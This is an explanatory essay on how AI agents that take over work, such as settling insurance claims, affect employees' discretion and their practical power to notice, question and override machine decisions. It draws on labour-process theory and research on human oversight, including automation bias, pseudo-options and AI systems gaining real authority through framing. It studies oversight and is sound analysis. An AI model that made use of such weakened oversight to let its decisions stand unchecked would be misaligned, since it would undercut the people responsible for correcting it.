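# How AI agents at work change employees' discretion and their power to oversee machine decisions

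## Discretion, skill and oversight: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools and acting on files, records or accounts. When a firm gives work to agents, some of the people who used to do that work no longer make decisions they once made, and others start monitoring the software. The chance that someone catches a wrong decision then depends on how the firm has arranged those jobs.

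AI agents change what social scientists call the labour process, which is the way a firm organises work, who controls that work and what skill it uses. Researchers study it at the point where people do the work. The idea comes from Karl Marx and rests on a distinction that *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) sets out. Workers sell their labour power, meaning their capacity to work for an agreed period, whereas employers need labour, meaning the work itself. An insurer that hires a clerk for eight hours has bought only the capacity and must still make sure that claims get settled. The field has therefore long studied control, which the economist Richard Edwards divided into direction, evaluation and discipline. When firms use software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers, researchers call this algorithmic management. An agent that settles claims takes over the work and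 need not manage anybody, though one firm may well use both such agents and algorithmic management.

### A claims team

At a fictitious insurer, claims handlers used to read each claim, ask the customer for anything missing, decide whether the policy covered the loss, set the amount and release the money. An AI agent now reads, decides and pays the claims. The handlers still work there and can see every decision in a log. They take calls from customers who complain, and the company's rules still entitle them to reverse any decision they think is wrong.

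Some employees already have jobs rather like this. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The five in finance worked with automated underwriting systems that approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the results to customers. Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for this situation, in which the worker answers for an outcome that the system decided. The clinicians in the study made the final decisions themselves and used the software for advice, so an employee's position depended a good deal on where the employer had put the system in the chain of decisions. Five interviews are too few to show how common the bankers' situation is, and software that approves or refuses a loan is much simpler than an agent that handles a claim from first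 letter to payment. But the claims handlers face the same kind of problem, with more decisions to answer for.

### Why skill and discretion are different things

Skill is what a person must know and be able to do to perform a job, as distinct from what they may decide. Task discretion is an employee's say over which tasks to do, how to do them, how hard to work and to what standard. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, measures discretion in Britain's Skills and Employment Survey 2024 by averaging each person's answers on those four items, which range from "a great deal" of influence to "not much at all". *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues from the same research team, measures skill by the qualifications someone would need to get the job today, the length of the training, and the time it took to learn to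 do the job well. A person could score high on all three skill measures and still have little discretion because they need a supervisor's permission to act.

People confuse skill with discretion because complex work is hard to specify in advance, so managers tend to leave more of it to the worker's judgement. Green (2011), in *What is Skill?*, accepts this link and treats autonomy as a complement to complexity. But he objects to including autonomy in the definition of skill, because even closely rule-bound work can be complex. An insurance claims handler who must apply forty pages of policy wording to a claim for a flooded basement, and may never depart from it, does skilled work with little discretion. A caretaker who plans his own rounds may have plenty of discretion in a job that takes a week to learn.

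An older Dutch survey gives some idea of how often skill and discretion differ within a job. De Witte and Steijn (2000), in *Automation, Job content, and Underemployment*, used answers that a panel of working people gave at the end of 1994. They scored each job for complexity and autonomy and split both scales at the average. They counted 403 jobs that were high on both, 143 that were low on both, 238 that combined high complexity with low autonomy, and 236 that combined low complexity with high autonomy, so 46% of the jobs were mixed. If complexity and autonomy were unrelated, about 402 jobs would be expected to score high on both, which is almost exactly the number that did. Splitting a scale in two discards information and may hide a weak link, but these figures do not support treating discretion as part of skill.

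Researchers have also disagreed about automation partly because they measured different things. Spenner (1990), in *Skill*, described an emerging consensus that skill, in the broad sense used at the time, had two dimensions, "substantive complexity" and "autonomy-control". De Witte and Steijn report that he had noticed that researchers who measured complexity mostly found that jobs were improving, while those who measured autonomy found decline.

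Deskilling can mean a fall in the skill a job requires or in the skill a person keeps, and upskilling can mean a rise in either. When the agent starts work, the claims handlers' job may immediately require less skill, although they still know everything they knew before. It takes longer to find out whether they forget how to assess a claim. If they lose the right to decide claims, that is a loss of discretion rather than either kind of deskilling.

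### Notice, question, override

Practical oversight is the actual ability of people in a firm to notice, question and override machine decisions, regardless of what the rules allow. People notice a decision when they see that it is or may be wrong, question it when they raise it with someone, and override it when they stop, change or reverse it so that the human decision takes effect. If a claims handler notices that a claim was wrongly refused but tells no one, the claim stays refused.

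Some arithmetic shows how the steps combine. The figures are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. Staff notice 60% of the wrong ones, raise half of what they notice, and succeed in 70% of the cases they raise:

errors stopped = 50 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 10.5

So about 40 of the 50 errors go uncorrected, even though the team notices most of them. The insurer could try to improve any one step.

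| Illustrative case | Errors noticed | Errors questioned | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Staff notice 90% | 45 | 22.5 | 15.75 |
| Staff question 90% of what they notice | 30 | 27 | 18.9 |
| Staff succeed in 90% of what they raise | 30 | 15 | 13.5 |

Because the shares multiply, raising a step to 90% helps most where that step was weakest, which in this team is questioning. Even if staff noticed every error, they would stop only 17.5 errors if they still questioned only half of what they saw. An insurer that only bought better dashboards would leave that weakness in place.

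This calculation is too simple in at least two ways. It treats the steps as independent, but a handler who notices more errors may have less time to pursue each one, and the extra errors may be subtle and hard to argue. It also leaves out the 950 correct decisions. If staff mistakenly challenged 2% of those and won 70% of the challenges, they would overturn 13.3 correct decisions, more than the 10.5 wrong ones they stop with the starting figures.

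In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out what makes a person effective at overseeing an AI system, a role that the European Union's AI Act is due to make compulsory for high-risk systems. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, meaning that she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, such as the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of her decision situation, including what might go wrong and which action would prevent it. She must have self-control, meaning that she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through. She must also have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to fulfil the purpose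 of the role. How much power or knowledge is sufficient depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

Noticing depends mainly on epistemic access, but it also takes self-control, since a person whose job is dull enough cannot keep her mind from wandering. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to a stimulating task and to the overseer's autonomy, so an employee's discretion affects how well she oversees. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues list it as a threat to every condition except causal power.

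Overseers can override a decision only if they have real causal power over it. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. The handlers' right to reverse a payment would be a pseudo-option if the money had already gone and the insurer never tried to recover it.

None of the four conditions is specifically about questioning, which depends on self-control, fitting intentions and the people nearby. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand because she fears she could not justify the change. Another reason to count questioning separately is that oversight can involve more than one person. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when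 necessary, and they expect firms to spread it over several roles: people who check single outputs, developers who watch for trends, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. In the claims team, a handler may know that the agent misreads a clause about burst pipes, while only a systems manager can change how it reads the clause. The error will be fixed only if the handler speaks up and the manager listens.

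The four conditions also matter for blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. By that standard, a bank clerk who can only relay a loan refusal is not morally responsible for it, even if the customer and the employer hold him to account. Gaube and colleagues warn against such arrangements, in which people are held responsible for harm they cannot prevent and everyone else wrongly believes that a human is in control.

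### Formal and real authority

A right to override may be genuine and still go unused. Aghion and Tirole (1997) developed economists' standard explanation for this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which deals with bosses and their human subordinates. They distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and usually lies with whoever has the information.

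In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability with more effort. An informed boss picks the project she likes best. An uninformed boss "rubber-stamps" whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because his project is probably tolerable and a blind choice of her own might turn out worse. She could refuse, but she has no information that would justify it. The subordinate therefore holds real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, his choice prevails in 72% of cases, although she formally approves it each time.

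The boss's incentive to investigate is the part that matters most for oversight. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her own effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

and so each increase in E is worth (1 − αe) × B to her. Suppose α is 0.9. With a subordinate who is informed half the time, finding out for herself is worth 0.55B. With one who is informed 95% of the time it is worth 0.145B, about a quarter as much. The better and more like-minded the subordinate, the less it pays to check him. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency push real authority downwards too, since a boss with many subordinates or little time investigates each proposal less.

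Much of this carries over when a claims handler takes the boss's place and an AI agent takes the subordinate's. The handler may reverse any decision, but only the agent has processed the file. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system used for management decisions can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even where managers keep the formal sign-off. The comparison is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's main reason for delegating is that a subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way, and software has no career interests to motivate it. It is also not obvious whose preferences the software reflects. Park argues that commercial models at least partly reflect the vendor's. The vendor trains the model, and neither the firm that configures it nor the employee who puts questions to it can undo what that training has fixed.

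A firm might also give the agent the formal right to decide and let its decisions stand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a result from Athey and colleagues (2020) that giving an AI formal authority can weaken workers' incentive to gather information. A firm may then do better to leave the decision with people, even if the AI predicts more accurately, provided the information they gather is valuable enough. For the claims team, this means that the share of wrong decisions the handlers notice, 60% in the example, may fall once they learn that their checks don't affect the outcome.

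### The positions in dispute

Harry Braverman and the writers who follow him argue that managers use machinery to take planning and judgement away from workers and leave them to carry out instructions. The sociologist Daniel Bell and others expected technical change to require more knowledge from workers and involve them more in planning their own work. A third group argues that the outcome depends on the choices managers make when they introduce technology and on what workers can win by resisting or bargaining, rather than on the technology itself. De Witte and Steijn proposed that automation makes jobs more complex while reducing workers' autonomy. If so, the claims handlers would need more knowledge to do their jobs but have less freedom to make decisions.

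## The view that automation takes judgement away from workers

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) argued that most workers were losing both their knowledge of the work and their say over it. Writers on occupations kept saying that modern jobs needed ever more education, yet some of them also complained that employers had cut jobs into pieces too small to interest anyone. Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, thought the complaint was closer to the truth. He attributed the workers' losses to the way employers control labour, and saw machinery as one of the means they use.

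### How planning moved to the office

The argument starts from Marx's observation that an employer buys workers' hours rather than the work itself. Early employers tried to avoid this problem by buying finished work. They sent materials to people who worked at home and were paid by the piece, or they paid subcontractors who hired their own gangs. Some subcontractors in British coal mines had as many as 150 workers under them. These arrangements fixed the cost of each unit, but the workers controlled the method, so the employer could not reorganise it. Gathering workers under one roof gave employers control over hours and diligence, but workers still mostly decided the details of how to do their jobs.

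Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American who had apprenticed as a patternmaker and machinist, became a gang boss at the Midvale Steel Works, where he fought his machinists over output for two or three years. By his own account, they had agreed among themselves to produce about a third of what they could. Taylor decided that managers were losing such fights through ignorance, and he reckoned that his men's combined knowledge was ten times his own. To collect that knowledge, he began experiments on metal cutting in 1880. They lasted 26 years and included at least 30,000 tests, varying twelve factors such as the depth of the cut and the hardness of the metal. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on it.

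Once managers had the knowledge, they could plan a job without the worker. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," Taylor wrote, and he wanted a planning department to do it. The department would tell each man, usually in writing and at least a day ahead, what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution. He prefers the phrase to "mental and manual labour" because managers can divide office work in the same way. In his account, checking moves to an office that follows production on paper, while the people on the shop floor work "more or less blindly".

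Machines make the separation harder to undo. A machinist with an instruction card might still know enough to see that the card was wrong. After the Second World War, the US Air Force paid for research on numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to a coded tape. Braverman points out that a machinist could have prepared the tape, since he already knew how to cut metal. Managers usually split the job instead between a programmer who planned the cuts at a desk, a lower-paid worker who punched the tape, and an operator who tended the machine. An operator who never learned to choose a cutting speed has little basis for objecting to the one on the tape.

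The evidence for this last step is uneven. Braverman cites one company's reply to a survey, which put the cost of training a conventional operator at about twelve times that of training one for the new machines. But in 1968 no more than 1% of machine tools in industry were of the new kind, so he was partly forecasting. He had better support from James Bright of Harvard Business School, who studied thirteen highly mechanised production systems in the 1950s and graded machinery on seventeen levels. Bright found that the skill operators needed rose over the first four levels, up to power tools guided by hand, and fell after that. On the highest levels the operator became "a sort of watchman". But Bright only suggested this pattern as an average, and it covers the machines' operators, not their designers.

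### The Babbage principle

Employers also divided work because it cost less. Charles Babbage, the English designer of early calculating machines, explained why in 1832. If one person does a whole job, the employer must pay for the skill the hardest part requires, even while that person does the easy parts. If the employer divides the job, he can buy only as much of each skill as he needs.

Suppose one hour of an eight-hour job needs a skill that costs $60 an hour, and the other seven need a skill that costs $20 an hour.

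One craftsman does everything: 8 × $60 = $480

The firm splits the job: (1 × $60) + (7 × $20) = $200

The firm saves $280 without anyone working faster. Babbage calculated a similar saving in pin-making, where employing only all-round craftsmen would have more than doubled the manufacturer's labour costs. Braverman also cites American meatpackers, who divided cattle butchering into more than thirty specialties with twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour.

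The split job could take fourteen extra hours of $20 labour, or lead to $280 in extra mistakes, before the saving disappeared. The firm may not count mistakes that customers pay for. A manager who would rather keep the craftsmen has to compete with rivals who have split the work, so Braverman thinks the market imposes the principle on employers too.

Splitting the work also affects who can oversee it. If a firm does eight of these jobs a day, eight craftsmen could do one each, and each would understand the whole job. After the split, one skilled person and seven cheaper workers do the same eight jobs. People who cannot judge the whole job now do seven-eighths of the work, and the person who can judge it spends only an hour on each job. According to an editorial that Braverman quotes from a foundry workers' journal of Taylor's time, a craftsman's most valuable knowledge was what let him cope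 with variations in materials and conditions. A firm most needs somebody to notice errors in such cases, because written instructions cover them badly.

### Six ways to control workers with software

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, updated this tradition in a review of research on algorithmic management. They took Edwards's three parts of control (direction, evaluation and discipline) and found two mechanisms for each. The software they describe mostly told people what to do, whereas an agent does the work itself. They also studied employers' control over workers, not workers' checks on machines. But their examples show how each mechanism can weaken one or more steps of oversight.

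| Mechanism | What employers use the software to do | Steps it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Show workers only some information and allow only some actions | Noticing, questioning |
| Recommending | Steer workers towards the decision the employer prefers | Noticing, overriding |
| Recording | Track what workers do in detail, often in real time | Questioning |
| Rating | Score workers, often from other people's feedback | Questioning |
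| Replacing | Remove workers who perform badly or do not comply | Overriding |
| Rewarding | Reward behaviour that the employer has defined in advance as correct | Overriding |

Restricting what workers see can hide evidence of a mistake. Food-delivery platforms showed drivers only some of the available shifts and orders, and the drivers could not tell what was missing. Some online labour platforms also kept workers from speaking to a human manager, so a worker who spotted a problem had nobody to raise it with.

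When software recommends an action without explaining why, workers have no way to test the recommendation. Salespeople at a telecommunications company could not see why their software preferred certain customers, and its choices often conflicted with their own judgement. They only pretended to follow it, and the company eventually fired many of them. Being able to override a system is also of little use to workers who cannot do their jobs without it. In its large warehouses, Amazon used software that stored goods wherever there was space, and when the software broke down, workers had no way to find the items.

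Workers who are recorded and rated take a risk when they ask questions. One warehouse operator scored workers using handheld scanners, which tracked time spent searching a bin that did not contain the right item. Anyone who stopped to find out why the item was missing risked a lower score and an alert to a manager. Another company gave each contractor a single rating, based partly on what managers, colleagues and clients thought of their work and personality. Contractors with higher ratings got better access to new projects, so a contractor might hesitate to tell a client that the software was wrong.

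Uber drivers could override the software in a small way by refusing a trip it assigned, but the platform could remove drivers who refused too many. Rewards discourage overrides more gently. Kellogg and colleagues describe employers who reward approved behaviour in real time and sometimes turn the work into a game. Overriding a decision usually departs from approved behaviour, so workers under such a scheme earn more by letting decisions stand.

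These examples probably overstate the pressure on permanent staff, because many come from platforms that treat workers as contractors and can dismiss them at once. Losing discretion also does not always make decisions worse. Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, used machine learning instead of the volunteers' judgement to choose which messages to answer first. The software's analysis showed that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid, and the response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

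### Did Braverman idealise craft work?

Qin and Cheon say the main criticisms of Braverman include that he romanticised craft work and that he treated workers as passive. Edwards and others tried to correct the second fault by studying resistance. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that Braverman answered the charge of nostalgia in his own introduction. He wrote that he had always been a moderniser and that basing work on science was necessary for human progress. He said his nostalgia was for "an age that has not yet come into being", in which workers would themselves master science-based production.

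That answers the charge of sentimentality, but craft may still be an unfair measure of skill. A craftsman had deep knowledge and decided how to use it, so anyone who takes him as the standard will see a decline when a worker loses either one. Braverman is also quick to dismiss other kinds of skill. He asks whether learning to read a dial in a chemical plant is any harder than learning to tell the time, although he quotes a plant operator who insisted the job took skill and resented a supervisor who thought otherwise.

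Whether workers appear to have lost skill also depends on the starting point. Taylor argued that his system let labourers do much of the machinists' work for higher wages than they had earned before, which was a promotion for them. Braverman replies that such promotions happen while an industry is growing and drawing in people from farms, and that they hide a long decline in skill because each generation judges skill by a lower standard. He may be right, but the history of the machinist's trade cannot establish this for the whole workforce.

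The craft standard is easier to defend for oversight, since someone judging a whole decision needs to understand all of it. But craftsmen did not always use their knowledge to correct problems. Taylor said that the Midvale machinists broke their machines on purpose and blamed him for driving them too hard. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have fitting intentions as well as knowledge, and by Taylor's account the machinists lacked those intentions.

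### What the view predicts for AI agents

Braverman died in 1976, so others have to apply his argument to predict the effects of agents. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* applies it to AI in general, which it treats as a more advanced form of the automation he described.

At the fictitious insurer, his argument implies that a few specialists will set the agent's rules without the claims handlers. It also implies that as experienced handlers leave, the insurer will replace them with lower-paid people who have never assessed a claim, because paying skilled wages for taking calls is the waste that Babbage identified. The new staff may inherit the right to reverse the agent's decisions without being able to tell which ones are wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing the pay, qualifications and training of the people who hold that right before and after a firm brings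 in agents.

This view fits poorly with employees who decide what to do and leave the agent to carry it out. A market analyst might choose the question and the method, then have an agent gather and analyse the data and draft the report. She still plans the work, unlike Taylor's machinists, who carried out work that others had planned.

The Babbage principle can explain this. In the example above, the seven simple hours cost $140 and the skilled hour costs $60. If an agent could do either part for very little money, the firm would save more by giving it the simple work and keeping the person who plans. Braverman's argument about control fits less well, because managers who wanted to dictate every step would not leave the planning to that person.

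His defenders have at least two replies. One is to count everyone affected. The firm that once needed eight craftsmen, and later one skilled person with seven helpers, now needs only the skilled person. She keeps her judgement, but the other seven jobs are gone, and nobody else at the firm is close enough to the work to notice her mistakes or the agent's.

The other reply is that managers may then divide the planning itself. This happened with numerically controlled machine tools. Skilled machinists often did the programming at first, but Braverman reports that firms increasingly hired technical college graduates, who were cheaper. One new system cut the time to program a part from four or five hours to less than half an hour, and another came with a vocabulary of ten words that a shop worker could learn to use within a week. An employer could do much the same to the analyst by having specialists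 write standard instructions for the agent and leaving her to pick one from a menu.

Braverman did not think that technology made this loss of judgement inevitable. In a talk reprinted in the 1998 edition of his book, he observed that a single machine now did all the steps that Adam Smith's pin-makers had divided among themselves. He argued that a group of workers could run, repair and improve such a machine together with no loss of output. He expected employers to divide the work anyway, because they could pay most workers less if only a few specialists understood the process. An agent that handles a claim from first letter to payment also combines steps that were once divided among workers. If firms generally let the employees who work with agents set the rules, inspect the steps and change them, even after agents become routine, then Braverman was wrong about what employers would do. Measuring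 how employees and agents share decisions is one way to test his prediction.

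## The view that automation raises what workers must know and decide

When a machine takes over a task, it can also record how it did the task. A worker who learns to read that record may learn things about the process that no craftsman knew. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argued this in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), after several years of research in pulp mills, offices and other workplaces that had recently computerized. In her terms, a computer automates when it carries out a process, and it "informates" when it turns the process into data that people can see and discuss. Braverman had described a loss of knowledge among machine operators who got instructions on a tape, and Zuboff thought this loss could be reversed when operators also got information back.

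### From touch to data

Before the mills computerised, operators judged pulp partly by its feel and smell. They knew a great deal but seldom put it into words, and managers spoke of the "art" of running a plant. Zuboff calls this action-centred skill. After computerisation, operators followed the process on screens in a control room. When a number jumped, they had to work out whether the pulp had changed or a sensor had failed. They needed what Zuboff calls intellective skills, the ability to connect symbols with things they could not see, draw explicit conclusions and reason through procedures.

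Many operators disliked the change at first and distrusted the data. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* quotes one operator from Zuboff's book asking, "What does that number actually mean?" Once they had matched the numbers to the plant, many went on to study trends and underlying causes, which nobody can see or touch even standing next to the vat. This is the most important part of Zuboff's case for oversight, because operators could use the new skill to find problems they would have missed with the old one.

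With the help of several coders, Burton-Jones reconstructed the theory behind Zuboff's stories. In his version, skill lets workers use the data, and using the data builds more skill. To start, workers need access to the data, enough education to reason from it, and colleagues to discuss its meaning with. The theory rests on case studies, and later researchers have relied on it but done little to develop it. Of 186 articles in leading information systems journals that cited Zuboff's book, Burton-Jones and his coders classed 153 as citing it only cursorily.

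### A century of rising skill

Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that effective automation generally enhances workers' skills. He argued that researchers would see this only if they counted wider responsibility, knowledge of procedures and the social skills that teamwork requires. In a mill, for example, a worker at the controls has more responsibility than one using a hand tool, because a mistake can spoil everything that passes through the plant rather than one piece. His conclusion covers only effective automation, and a firm may automate badly or care only about cutting wages.

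In *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, Adler (2004) reports that the share of all American workers in professional and technical jobs rose from 4% in 1900 to 16% in 2000, while the share working as machine operatives or non-farm labourers fell from 26% to 12%. In 1900, 6% of 17-year-olds had finished high school, compared with more than 80% at the end of the century.

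Braverman had anticipated such figures and advised readers to ignore them. He objected that official categories overlooked the skills of farm workers and credited factory operatives with skill merely because they worked with machines. He also thought that schools partly served to keep unemployed young people off the streets. Adler grants that these points have some force. But employers kept paying more for educated workers even as their numbers grew enormously, which is hard to explain unless at least some jobs had come to need what those workers knew. This is good evidence against the view that the whole workforce lost skill, but it is weaker evidence about any particular job, because average skill can rise when people leave simple jobs for complex ones, even if no job changes.

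### Which tasks the machine removes

In *Expertise* (2025), MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson propose that automation's effect on the skill a job requires depends on whether it removes the simple tasks or the expert ones. Suppose a job has three tasks, which need expertise of 2, 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale, an average of 4. If software takes over the two simple tasks, the average rises to 7. If it takes over the expert task instead, the average falls to 2.5, and many more people can do the job.

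The main example compares two US clerical occupations that both involved a lot of routine work and that computers transformed over the same period.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers mainly took over | Simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | More expert tasks, such as flagging items below the government support price |
| What remained | Solving problems and making decisions that need training | Counting, stocking and weighing |
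| Jobs, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.538 million |
| Jobs, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly wage, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly wage, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. The paper's theory is that expertise raises pay but also limits who can do the work, so a job that comes to need more expertise should pay better and employ fewer people than it otherwise would.

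Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, because two well-chosen examples are weak evidence. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They scored the expertise of each task by its wording, treating a word as expert if it was rare in ordinary English and belonged to a predictable field. Wages rose where occupations lost simple tasks or gained expert ones, and fell where the reverse happened. Employment moved in the opposite direction to wages, as they had predicted. Apart from this effect of expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink. Rare words are an indirect measure of expertise, although the scores predict which occupations pay more.

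Average expertise can rise without anyone learning anything. When a computer takes over the bookkeeping, an accounting clerk who could already trace discrepancies spends more of her day on them and needs no new knowledge. A job demands new knowledge when the employer adds harder tasks, and the study also counts those tasks.

The theory also assumes that everyone in an occupation must do all of its remaining tasks. Autor and Thompson do not model why firms bundle tasks, but they give travel expenses as an example of a task that is hard to hand over, since only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. The Babbage principle favours splitting jobs wherever possible, so the theory should apply best where splitting a job loses information. At the fictitious insurer, a handler who talks to a customer about a flooded basement may hear something that changes the decision, which is a reason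 to have the same person talk to the customer and make the decision.

Because the insurer's agent decides the claims itself, Autor and Thompson's theory points to the same loss of skill among handlers as Braverman's. If the agent only sorted documents and drafted letters, the handlers would be left with the coverage decisions, so their job would need more expertise on average.

### Can machines take over judgement?

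The theory would be more reassuring for workers if machines could never do the expert part of a job. Fernandez Macias (2026) argues for such a limit in *Can machines replace human workers?*, a working paper from the European Union's Joint Research Centre. He divides labour into an operational component (carrying out transformations that someone can specify) and an agentic component (interpreting situations, exercising judgement, adapting and innovating). He argues that machines can replace only the operational component, so employers must take the judgement out of a job before they can automate it. His historical example is Taylorism. In his view, AI only simulates agency, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as human workers can.

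Software development is a hard case for this claim. *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?* (2026), a brief by the consultant Joseph Antoun for the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, reports that by 2026 anyone could get working code by describing it in ordinary language. The person asking does not have to specify the steps, and programmers did not first have to give up their judgement to a planning department. If agentic labour means interpreting a request and adapting to circumstances, AI agents already do some of it. Antoun adds that working code can still be insecure or hard to maintain, so somebody must know what good code looks like. That is a reason to keep skilled people for now, but it depends on the quality of AI's work, which can improve.

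Fernandez Macias can still say that none of this is real agency. AI systems decline some requests, but largely because their vendors trained them to, which is hardly the same as a worker refusing. Yet an insurer can hand its claims to an agent whether or not the agent's judgement is real. If "agentic" work means work that requires the power to resist, we can no longer use the distinction to identify which tasks firms can automate.

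In a firm with fifty clerks, any of them can refuse to carry out an instruction they think is wrong. Fernandez Macias thinks it conceivable that a few people could end up with all the agency while machines carry out the rest of the work. In such a firm, a mistaken instruction from the top might reach thousands of customers without passing through anyone able to refuse it.

Antoun expects agents to create new skilled work in supervising them. Someone who uses AI to draft a text can review the draft, but someone who hands over a whole workflow must set its boundaries, monitor it, handle exceptions and know who is responsible when something goes wrong. In Autor and Thompson's terms, these are expert tasks that a firm could add to a job. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's brief plausibly describes what supervisors will need to know, but it does not show that firms are giving these tasks to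 the employees who used to do the work.

### More skill, but for fewer people

Even if the remaining jobs need more skill, there may be far fewer of them. Accounting clerks fell from three-quarters of the people in the two clerical occupations in 1980 to 43% in 2018, as the occupation that needed more expertise shrank and the one that needed less grew. Autor and Thompson attribute the fall in accounting jobs to a shortage of qualified people, but they acknowledge that clerks may instead have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Either way, the occupation whose members could still judge the accounts lost about half a million jobs.

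This need not mean less work overall. Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Data, algorithms and platforms*, describes the employment effects of automation as small and generally positive. Adler's figures also show that skilled occupations can grow over a century while particular trades decline. But a rise in skill across the workforce does not guarantee better oversight within any one firm, because an accounting clerk who retrains as a nurse is no longer there to notice a mistake in the ledger.

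A smaller expert team may notice fewer errors even if each member is better at recognising them. As an illustration, suppose an agent makes 50 wrong decisions. A large team that inspects 80% of all the agent's decisions and recognises 60% of the errors it sees would catch about 24. A smaller team of experts that recognises 90% but has time to inspect only 40% of the decisions would catch about 18.

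Large team: 50 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24 errors noticed

Small expert team: 50 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 errors noticed

If Zuboff is right, the experts might catch up by using the data to choose which decisions to inspect. If the 40% they inspected contained 60% of the errors, they would notice 27 of them. They would need a good record of what the agent did and the authority to choose what to inspect.

### Managers who kept the authority

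Zuboff found that managers often withheld that authority. At one paper mill, operators could at first see the same cost and price figures as their managers and used them to make profitable changes to the process. Managers then resisted the operators' responsibility for the system. One operator told her that managers took over the work because they had less job security than the unionized operators and needed something to show for themselves.

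Burton-Jones describes how such conflicts reinforce themselves. Managers limit workers' discretion because they don't trust workers to be smart enough, and workers who feel they have no discretion stop trying. When one plant performed disappointingly, Zuboff blamed the operators' "sins of omission", meaning their refusal to explore the data or use it to improve the process. Elsewhere, foremen manipulated the data because they did not trust their managers to interpret it correctly. A firm that uses its records to police people may therefore end up with worse records, which makes real errors harder to find.

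Zuboff also studied offices where computers produced plenty of information but the clerks' work did not become more intellectually demanding, because managers and designers had chosen to use the technology mainly to automate. She did not think this would always be the profitable choice. Where markets change quickly or the production process is not fully understood, she expected competition to push firms to let workers learn and act on what they learned. Braverman, by contrast, expected competition to push firms towards cheap, divided labour. Zuboff's argument seems stronger for a pulp mill with unexplained faults than for an office that handles the same simple form all day.

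Adler would not count every loss of discretion as a loss for workers. He calls autonomy "precisely the wrong yardstick" for skill, because it measures what the independent craftsman lost and leaves out the ability to work with others that replaced it. He even finds some good in Taylorism, since workers could cite its written standards when they argued with managers. Such shared knowledge can help employees question a machine's decision. But they may still have no power to change it, and his measure of skill would not show that lack of power.

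### Who would be able to notice errors

On this view, employees are best placed to notice an agent's errors if they still do expert work and can read a full record of what the agent does. They should be especially good at finding errors that form a pattern. A claims handler who sees one refused claim for a burst pipe may not suspect a mistake. If she can compare several hundred such claims, she may find that the agent refuses far more of them than her team used to, and work out that it is misreading the relevant policy clause.

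The handler may be worse at noticing when the record itself is wrong. A banker quoted by Zuboff said that under the manual systems "we had a smell for errors", and that nobody could sniff the new technology. If a customer writes the wrong date on a form and the agent copies it faithfully, the figures in the file will all agree. A handler who phones the customer may discover the mistake, which gives the insurer a reason to keep its experts in touch with customers as well as with the data.

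Researchers could test part of this view by planting errors in an agent's past decisions and asking two groups of employees to find them. One group would have the full record and training in reading it, while the other would have only the right to reverse decisions. Zuboff's theory predicts that the first group would find more errors. Braverman could accept that result and still doubt that many employers would pay for the training.

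## The view that managers and bargaining decide the outcome

A third group of writers doubts that automation generally reduces or increases workers' discretion. In their view, technology only sets limits. For example, nobody can inspect an agent's steps if it keeps no record of them. Within those limits, managers choose who decides what, and workers accept the choice, evade it or bargain over it. The same agent could therefore leave claims handlers in charge at one insurer and reduce them to relaying its decisions at another.

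### Strategies for controlling work

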